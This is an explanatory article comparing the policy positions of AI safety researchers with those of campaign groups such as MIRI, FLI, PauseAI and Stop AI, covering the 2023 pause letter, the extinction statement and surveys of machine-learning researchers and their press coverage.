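# How AI safety researchers' policy views compare with those of public advocates

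## Who is being compared, and which policies they argue over

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. A large part of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Many safety researchers worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Since 2023, several campaign groups have raised this worry with voters and lawmakers and asked governments to restrict or stop work on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Some researchers and campaigners want AI development stopped and others hold quite different views, though news reports often describe both groups as wanting a stop.

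### Three groups that overlap

AI safety researchers work mainly on reducing serious harm from advanced AI, at companies, universities or nonprofits. Machine-learning researchers build AI systems or publish research on them, and most do not work on safety. Public advocates work mainly to persuade the public and lawmakers to support limits on AI.

The press often fails to distinguish these groups. Within a few sentences, a September 2025 report on the site of KPBS (2025), a public broadcaster in San Diego, referred to "AI researchers" who have long warned of doom, "AI Doomers" who want to hit the brakes, and researchers into AI safety, so a reader could easily take them for one group.

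Some people belong to more than one group. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025) mentions Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch of the protest group PauseAI while doing a PhD at Oxford as an AI safety researcher. It also mentions David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who started Evitable, an organisation that aims to inform and organise the public about large-scale AI risks. Max Tegmark does AI research at MIT and is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which runs campaigns. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the campaign group ControlAI lists him on its website as an endorser. The same page lists him as an adviser to two AI companies, xAI and Scale.

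The comparison depends on how people who are both researchers and advocates are classified. If Miller and Krueger count only as advocates, the remaining researchers will look more moderate than if the two stay in the researcher group.

### The advocacy groups and what they ask for

Seven organisations come up repeatedly in the debate. The demands below come mostly from their own publications.

| Group | Founding year | Current central demand |
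| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Stop AI development until someone solves alignment |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public backs it |
| Encode | 2020 | Pass AI safety laws, and keep Congress from overriding the states' own |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Adopt safety standards (alongside its research and training work) |
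| ControlAI | 2023 | Prohibit the development of superintelligent AI |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Pause advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding treaty |
| Stop AI | 2024 | Permanently ban smarter-than-human AI |

MIRI, the oldest of these groups, has changed the most. According to its own history, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and research on that problem became MIRI's main work. By 2020 its leaders doubted that anyone would solve it in time, and in 2023 they shifted much of their effort to warning the public. MIRI still employs researchers, some of whom now write policy. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would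 halt dangerous advances but leave people with access to current, safe AI applications, even though MIRI's website calls for stopping AI development "altogether". MIRI wants the halt because it believes catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026).

FLI organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and PauseAI took its idea from that letter. In October 2025, FLI released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (Reuters, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all intellectual work.

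Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI, a network of local groups. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue for funding the international organisation and note that PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leaders and approach. They describe PauseAI as small, with less than $600,000 of funding over three years and 300 people at its largest protest, in London.

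Stop AI split from that circle over tactics. PauseAI, as quoted by Transformer, says its leadership would not let Stop AI's eventual founders take illegal direct action. Stop AI protesters have since blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group has also turned against people outsiders would take for its allies, including Yudkowsky. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) contrasts Stop AI's civil disobedience with the AI safety movement's usual practice of working on the inside with labs, research centres and think tanks.

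ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, briefs politicians rather than holding demonstrations. By its own count, it has briefed more than 300 so far. Over 100 British lawmakers support its campaign.

The remaining two organisations ask for much less. The Center for AI Safety describes its mission as conducting safety research, building the field of safety researchers and advocating for safety standards. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in July 2020 while in high school, works on particular bills. Its website calls it "pro-human pro-AI".

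Several of the stricter groups would also reject the label "anti-AI", which the headline of Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) applied to two of them. Supporters of PauseAI objected to the label in comments under Transformer's guide, and Transformer amended the article to clarify that not all the groups oppose every form of AI. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI would stay legal under its proposal, which would ban only more powerful general-purpose systems.

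### The policies, from weakest to strongest

1. Transparency and testing rules. Developers must publish their safety plans, report incidents or test their models for dangerous abilities, and may otherwise carry on. The Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*, a short profile of Encode's general counsel, credits him with a central part in one such law, California's SB 53. Encode has also worked on New York's RAISE Act and against federal preemption, in which a national law would override state rules like these.

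2. Conditional commitments. A company or government promises to stop, or to add safeguards, if a model reaches a stated level of danger. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes an international version. Countries would pause AI once AI safety institutes, the public bodies that assess advanced models, judged the risks unacceptable.

3. Building the means to slow down. Governments and companies prepare the monitoring, the legal powers and the technical tools for a slowdown without yet deciding to use them. MIRI's research agenda for an "Off Switch" belongs here, as does the July 2026 statement in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked for tools to pace automated AI development.

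4. Slowing now. Frontier work continues at a deliberately lower speed. PauseAI (2024) lists some indirect ways of doing this, such as banning training on copyrighted material and holding developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models.

5. A temporary pause. Companies stop training more capable models for a set time or until they meet a condition.

6. A prohibition on superintelligence. The law forbids one kind of system and leaves the rest alone.

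7. An indefinite halt. Frontier development stops with no set end.

The order is only rough. A pause would affect the next model a company plans to train, whereas a ban on superintelligence might let companies continue until they came close to building it, so someone could consistently support the ban and oppose the pause. Senator Bernie Sanders wants both. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes him asking for an "immediate PAUSE" on advanced AI and a "permanent BAN" on superintelligence. As Sanders and Casar summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal regulator is running with clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

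What a ban would cover also depends on how it defines superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar bill counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. FLI's definition requires AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. ControlAI sets a much higher threshold, requiring AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people commonly use for AI at about human level. A ban on AI that matches humans might cover such a model immediately, but a ban using ControlAI's definition almost certainly would not.

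Pauses and halts also overlap. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. If alignment is unsolvable, which the proposal says is possible, nobody should ever train them. MIRI wants development stopped until someone solves alignment, and it thinks the field is not on track to do so. These conditions are nearly the same, and the difference between PauseAI's "pause" and MIRI's "stop" lies largely in how soon each group expects its condition to be met, if ever.

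People who support a strong measure may still oppose weaker ones. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes the group's effort to keep an international summit from endorsing "scaling policies", under which companies continue building larger models as long as they follow stated safeguards. ControlAI fought these conditional commitments because it saw them as permission to continue scaling.

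Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supports making developers show that a system is safe but declines to take the next step and call for a moratorium. He signed FLI's 2025 statement, which asks for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The institute's page about the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Tegmark saying that experts "want to ban it". It also quotes Russell calling the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

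For now, requiring AI developers to pass a safety test might have much the same effect as banning development. In his endorsement on ControlAI's site, Russell argues that no developer today could comply with an effective regulation, because the companies don't understand their own systems. If a company did pass the test later, Russell's rule would let it proceed, but a permanent ban of the kind Stop AI wants would not.

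### Surveys, signatures and essays

What researchers think about all this has to come from surveys, from signatures on open letters, or from what individuals write and tell reporters.

Only a survey can show what share of a group holds a view, and it does so well only if the people who answer resemble those who don't. The distortion that arises when they differ is called a selection effect. Choice of profession causes a similar distortion before any survey begins, and PauseAI's FAQ is fairly candid about this for a campaign document. It reports that AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. For AI researchers in general, it gives a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%. The FAQ then points out that people who fear bad outcomes are more likely to go into safety work, and people who expect benefits are more likely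 to go into AI, so the safety researchers' figures are probably skewed upward and the general figures downward.

At least half of the general researchers answered 5% or less, but a minority with high answers pulled the mean up to 14%. A campaigner can therefore quote 14% and a sceptic 5% without either misreporting the results. Neither number measures views on policy. A researcher who puts the risk at 30% may still think a halt is unworkable, or likely to let somebody less careful take the lead.

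Question wording can distort poll results as much as selection can. FLI published a poll of Americans along with its 2025 statement. In Hardin's summary, 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, 73% supported robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark summarized the poll as showing that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to count everyone who did not choose the unregulated status quo, which would include people who want modest rules and perhaps people with no opinion. The 64% figure is much closer to a measure of support for prohibition, but it refers to a conditional ban, and a question about a permanent one could easily have drawn a different number.

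Signatures have the advantage that real people put their names to a known text, but they don't show how many others read it and declined. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts over 50,000 signatories to the 2025 FLI statement, but not the people who chose not to sign. Someone who signed the center's 2023 statement, which only acknowledged a risk of extinction, but not the 2025 one may have rejected the prohibition or may never have read the invitation to sign. Employees of AI companies have a further reason not to sign, since their employers can read the list.

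Signers also have to endorse the whole text, and they can interpret it differently. The newsletter's heading called the FLI statement a "moratorium", the word Russell rejected.

Unlike the other two kinds of evidence, essays and interviews let people explain which conditions would change their mind. They are also the least representative of the three, because people with strong opinions are more likely to write at length and reporters tend to call people who have given them good quotes before. A writer's job also affects which position they promote. Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better one if it emerged. They campaign for the pause anyway because a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand" and cannot rally behind a hedged portfolio of options. Their own position is thus more flexible than their group's slogan. A safety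 researcher will look like the more careful thinker if their long essay is compared with that slogan, but some of the difference will be due to the format.

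## The 2023 pause letter and the people who signed it

The first call for an AI pause to get worldwide attention was an open letter that FLI published in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a six-month pause, but no company paused, and developers have since trained many models far more capable than GPT-4. The letter is still useful for comparing researchers with advocates, because two students asked some of the signatories why they had signed, and many of the answers had little to do with a pause.

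### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the labs did not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

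The letter also lists longer-term policies, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for AI-generated content, liability for harm, and public funding of safety research. Most are much milder than a pause, and a signatory could easily have cared more about them. The dangers in the letter are just as varied, ranging from propaganda and the automation of jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace people.

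The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) that the pause would affect only a handful of developers, not AI research in general or products already on the market. FLI suggested using the amount of computation used in training to decide which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4". It acknowledged that the governance measures would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would help build the political will for them.

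### Who signed, and why

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits. Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and founded the Montreal AI institute Mila. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives a total of over 50,000 for the same spring, which may include names that FLI had not yet checked.

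Some of the early signatures on the letter were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* cites a Vice report that the fakes included Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. FLI explained that the letter had leaked onto social media before its planned release, and tightened its checks on signatures.

Several people who worked on AI safety signed the letter. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director; Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative; and three research scientists from DeepMind, which would have had to stop training its largest models under the pause. But the list also includes physicists, philosophers, entrepreneurs and a children's author, and many of the computer scientists on it worked on something other than safety.

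Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote their paper for a class at MIT. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, then added nearly every early signatory from MIT, hoping that a shared MIT email address would get more replies. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, some through online forms, and they spoke to 21 signatories. They acknowledge that their sample was small and biased.

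None of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec spoke to was strongly confident that a pause was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Some disliked the text. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. But Struckman and Kupiec collected most of these answers in late April and early May, after a month in which no company had paused, so people may have remembered their expectations as lower than they were.

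Most of these signatories wanted attention from one audience or another. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, had regulators in mind because he thought that they, unlike a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Joe Kwon would have been satisfied if the public heard about the risks and the proposed rules, even if the moratorium failed. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics, was thinking of developers. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind, and he felt the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious".

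Most interviewees also did not share FLI's focus on extinction. They talked about misinformation, scams, job losses and the power of a few large companies. All of them thought developers were moving too fast and that AI needed significant regulation, but they disagreed widely about how much. James Koppel thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. He wanted regulators to be able to inspect the training data and the training process. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, favoured strong regulation of industry as long as it left research alone.

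The 37 replies were self-selected, so they can't be used to estimate what share of signatories wanted a pause. The interviews do show that quite a few serious people signed without wanting a pause, or at least not the one the letter proposed. They show much less about safety researchers, since few of the people quoted worked on safety.

### Researchers who did not sign

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article published on 29 March, he said that a six-month moratorium was better than none and that he respected the people who had signed. But he expected that building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and he knew of no survival plan that six more months would make possible.

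He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. The cap would have to fall over the years, because better algorithms can produce the same ability with less computation. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

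Some readers took this as a call for violence or nuclear strikes. In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky explained that he meant lawful force by states, using conventional weapons, under a policy they had announced in advance. The nuclear risk would come from possible retaliation by the other side. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

The article divided readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people who worry about AI risk post. In the discussion thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter said the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, thought doom was more than 99% likely without it. The commenter put the likelihood below 20%, however, and called the plan "absolutely insane". Another worried that safety researchers would lose credibility with people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve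 the world. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what it takes to treat AI like nuclear weapons. The comments aren't a representative sample, but the objections came from people who took the danger seriously.

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending that year at OpenAI working on AI safety, explained why he had not signed the letter either. He asked the signatories whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, why they had picked six months over six weeks or six years, and how anyone would decide that it was safe to resume. He was also puzzled by signatories who had been mocking GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier. He thought Yudkowsky had consistent answers to all of this, but he found Yudkowsky's story in which everyone dies much less likely than Yudkowsky did.

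He did not oppose a pause in principle, and a single major tragedy caused by a generative AI model might have persuaded him to support one. He also wrote that people might be surprised by how many of his colleagues at OpenAI had discussed slowing down or even argued for it forcefully. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes nobody from OpenAI, so the letter would be a poor guide to opinion inside the company.

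The heads of the leading labs did not sign either. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later argued that only the signatories would have stopped and that nobody was in a position to monitor them. He thought a much longer moratorium could even have made things worse, because chips would have kept improving and far more people would have had the hardware to train a dangerous system when it ended. Hassabis had an obvious interest in not stopping, but advocates of a long pause still need to answer his point about chips.

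### The extinction statement

Hassabis had not signed the pause letter, but two months later he signed a 22-word statement released by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but named no policy.

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people had signed the extinction statement on the day of its release, far fewer than signed the pause letter. But the statement's support extended further into the leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's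 dangers. Neither they nor Hendrycks, who organised the statement, appear among the pause letter's prominent signatories. Bengio, Russell and Barto signed both texts. Meta's leaders appear on neither list.

Hendrycks deliberately left policy out of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. He told Roose that a long list of possible interventions would dilute the message, and that the statement was meant to unite experts who disagreed about what to do. He also called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their worries only in private. The statement itself gives a similar purpose, which was to show publicly how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Fortune (2023) was more critical, suggesting that the statement suited people like Altman because it played up the power of their technology without calling for any concrete action that might limit their options.

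Both explanations could be right. Either way, many people publicly said that AI might cause human extinction but were unwilling to ask for a six-month pause, or at least for FLI's version of it. Hendrycks deliberately left a demand for a halt out of the extinction statement, so the statement isn't evidence that experts want one.

### How newspapers reported the letter

The letter received extensive coverage. *FLI open letter*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists the New York Times, the BBC, the Washington Post, CNN and several other large outlets. Much of the coverage was about Elon Musk. He is fourth on FLI's own list of signatories, below Bengio, Russell and Bart Selman, a past president of the AI society AAAI, but headlines tended to put him first. Fortune (2023) led with Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and its headline called the pause a "ban". Mila announced the letter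 under the headline *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* and described it as a plea for safer AI systems.

Musk's involvement was relevant. PC Gamer reported that his foundation had given FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it the largest donor FLI listed. By July 2023 he had launched his own AI company, xAI. Still, people who read only the headlines could easily have taken the letter for a billionaire's project. Struckman and Kupiec complained that almost nobody had paid attention to most of the signatories.

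Several outlets focused on the letter's critics, especially researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, all of whom objected to the letter. In the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also thought the letter's priorities served FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

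The four then published a joint response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the site of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies who deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

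Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, said that hypothetical long-term risks distract from regulation people need now (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause*). In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres accused believers in a glorious long-term future of promoting human-level AI and then panicking at the speed of progress. BCS, the British professional body for computing, made the more familiar objection that a pause was unrealistic and would help bad actors (Fortune, 2023).

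FLI replied in its FAQ that both present and future harms need attention, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and other rules on existing systems. It also thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

The ethics researchers who criticized the letter wanted tougher rules on some matters than a temporary pause on training would have brought. They were not defending the AI companies, though this was hard to tell from a headline about tech experts "slamming" the letter. Critics' and signatories' views also overlapped more than the coverage suggested. Winfield and Vardi both signed the letter, but Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, and Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger" before any doomsday. Both could have endorsed much of what Gebru and her colleagues wrote.

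The argument resumed in May over the extinction statement. Columbia Journalism Review quoted a tweet in which Bender accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias.

### What the public thought of a pause

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months on certain large-scale AI systems, because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 41% strongly supported a pause and 28% moderately supported one, which makes the 69% that people usually quote. Another 9% were somewhat opposed, 4% were strongly opposed and 18% were not sure.

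The survey's sample is huge, but its wording encourages support for a pause. Respondents heard who was in favour and why, but nothing from the critics. The phrase "some kinds of AI development" is also vague enough to sound harmless.

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, tested how much the wording mattered. In their AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, they repeated YouGov's question with 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 and found 69.1% support. Support fell only to 65.9% when they framed the question from the critics' point of view. That difference is small given the margin of error of about three points, so the one-sided wording probably did not create the majority.

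Other answers in the AIMS survey suggest that this support was not very firm. Only 48.9% said that AI development was going too fast, while 30.0% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it too slow. Yet 71.0% agreed with government regulation that slows AI down. Some people apparently wanted to slow AI even though they had not said it was moving too fast, perhaps because survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given. A ban on AI smarter than humans got 62.9% support, nearly as much as the pause, which is a far milder measure.

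YouGov asked whether people would support a pause, whereas the doubts of Struckman and Kupiec's signatories were mostly about whether one would happen. The 69% support in the poll is therefore not evidence that the public was keener on a pause than the experts. Reiner, for example, thought a pause would be wise, so he would have counted as a supporter in the poll, whatever he thought of its chances.

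### What became of the demand

The Guardian (2023) reported six months after the letter that it had failed to win a pause in developing the most ambitious systems. Tegmark blamed competition, which he called a "race to the bottom", and said he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. But FLI wrote in its FAQ that UNESCO had used the letter to press governments for faster progress on AI ethics.

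Safety researchers moved on to discussing conditional commitments. The essay *We're Not Ready*, which is typical of that debate, would choose a worldwide pause but is unsure about a partial one. PauseAI continued to demand a pause, without the six-month limit, while FLI went on to call for a prohibition in 2025.

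## Surveys of machine-learning researchers and how the press reported them

When a newspaper or campaign group gives a percentage for what "AI experts" think, the number usually comes from a survey of machine-learning researchers. Survey organizers mostly find respondents through published papers, so anyone with a recent paper at a large AI conference may be invited, and most of those papers are not about safety. The results are a decent guide to what the wider field thinks of AI risk, but they can't show what safety researchers want. That requires surveys that separate safety researchers from the rest of the field.

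### How fast researchers want AI to advance

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), a November news article. The figure combines the two answers, so someone who wants companies to spend a few more months on testing counts the same as someone who wants them to stop for good.

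It still looks high compared with older results. In 2023, only about a third of respondents to the best-known survey of the field wanted slower AI progress. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but that survey asked about AI progress in general, not at the frontier, so the difference between the two numbers is a poor measure of any shift.

The older survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 under Katja Grace. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest wave is from 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up its respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". When a forum user asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace replied in July 2025 that they "should be out soon".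 In the meantime, people kept quoting the 2023 wave.

For that wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% replied. Most groups responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. But this check can only compare traits known for everyone invited, and nobody knows how worried the other 85% were.

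In one question, respondents chose which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Of those who answered, 34.7% preferred slower progress, 38.4% faster progress and 26.9% the current speed. Only about 5% chose "much slower", the option closest to a pause.

In 2023, most respondents did not favor a slowdown, but over 60% did not want to speed up either. Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect everyone equally, which set aside the common objection that somebody less careful would take the lead. Some of the 34.7% who favored slowing down might well have opposed a slowdown in one country, or one that relied on companies volunteering. The survey offered no option to stop, so it can't be used to count supporters of a halt.

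The answers also date from October 2023. Respondents then gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than respondents had estimated in 2022. Those whose preferred speed of AI progress depended on having two decades to prepare may have changed their minds since.

In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked more bluntly about speed, surveying researchers on whether they agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, Tech Brew (2025) reported. This does not necessarily show more caution than the AI Impacts result, because a person content with the current speed would also reject "as quickly as possible".

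### What else the researchers wanted

Researchers agree much more on safety research than on speed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey sent in autumn 2019 to all 2,652 authors at two major machine-learning conferences of the previous year, and to a follow-up group from 2016. A companion paper on ethics and governance drew on 524 researchers and reported that 68% thought AI safety deserved a higher priority than it had. AI Impacts found that the share wanting society to prioritise safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 (*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*), and it was 70% in 2023.

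Both surveys defined safety research broadly enough to include work on making models easier to interpret, which many researchers would like more of for reasons unrelated to extinction. Most of them would also lose nothing if safety research received more funding. In 2023, about twice as many respondents wanted more safety research as wanted slower progress, so support for safety research can't be taken as support for slowing down.

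The press has occasionally overstated the finding that 70% of surveyed researchers wanted AI safety research to be prioritized more. *Katja Grace*, a short profile in Time's list of influential people in AI, claimed that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research".

The UCL survey is the most useful one for comparing researchers with the public. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers in a large online preprint archive. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. They expect some self-selection among respondents. More than three quarters of them worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey is weakest on the companies that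 build frontier models.

The data on the public's views came mostly from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Researchers and the public differed most on AI's benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. More than a third of the public did not think AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

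The public and the researchers largely agreed on harms. Both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible negative effects. They differed only in fourth place, where the public put worse customer service and the researchers put reduced social interaction.

These researchers were optimistic about the technology but still favored some limits on companies. Two thirds thought developers should be responsible for what their systems do once people use them, and a majority thought industry had too much influence over research priorities. Only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, as did 43% of researchers in industry and 37% of the British public, though a quarter of the public answered "don't know".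 But most researchers also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which would make a later pause much harder to enforce because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 51% agreed. Those who agreed were much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable). Expecting very powerful AI seems to lead some researchers to favour speed and others to worry about the risks, which may partly explain why the field as a whole has no clear position on how fast to go.

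### The 36% who "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe

In spring 2023, shortly after the pause letter, several outlets reported that a third of AI researchers feared a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. A typical headline, from Improve the News' *Survey*, was "36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe".

The outlets took the 36% figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index report, which took it from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Julian Michael and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2022, about half a year before the release of ChatGPT. They received 480 responses and based their main results on the 327 people who had published at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, so the 36% is roughly 120 people.

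Respondents marked how far they agreed with each of a series of statements. The 36% includes people who agreed only weakly that decisions made by AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

"Fear" is a poor summary of agreement with that statement. A researcher who put the chance at 1% or 2% could reasonably call the catastrophe plausible without worrying much about it. The statement also leaves open how the catastrophe would happen. Someone worried about a faulty military system and someone worried about a superintelligence escaping human control could both agree with it, although they might want very different laws. The survey could also have understated how many people were worried, because those who expected AI to do serious damage on a smaller scale than a nuclear war had to disagree.

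Improve the News publishes opposing "narratives" beside each story, and in the first of these it used the survey to argue for a pause. It said that if a third of researchers were warning of a major catastrophe, it was time to stop and work out how to avoid one. In the same paragraph, it acknowledged that just 41% of researchers thought AI should be regulated. It also said nearly three quarters of them believed AI could "soon" bring revolutionary change, but the statement they had agreed with was about what could plausibly happen this century. Michael and colleagues had not asked about a pause, and their respondents were less supportive of regulation than the paragraph's conclusion suggests.

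### The 5% chance of extinction

AI Impacts' 2023 survey produced an even more popular number. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

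Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the 5% figure as a collective verdict. In its first sentence, the "leading AI scientists" give a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. But the researchers disagreed widely. AI Impacts reported that a third to a half of them, depending on the question, gave 10% or more. The headline also left out disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control. The article did quote the researchers' warning that expert predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

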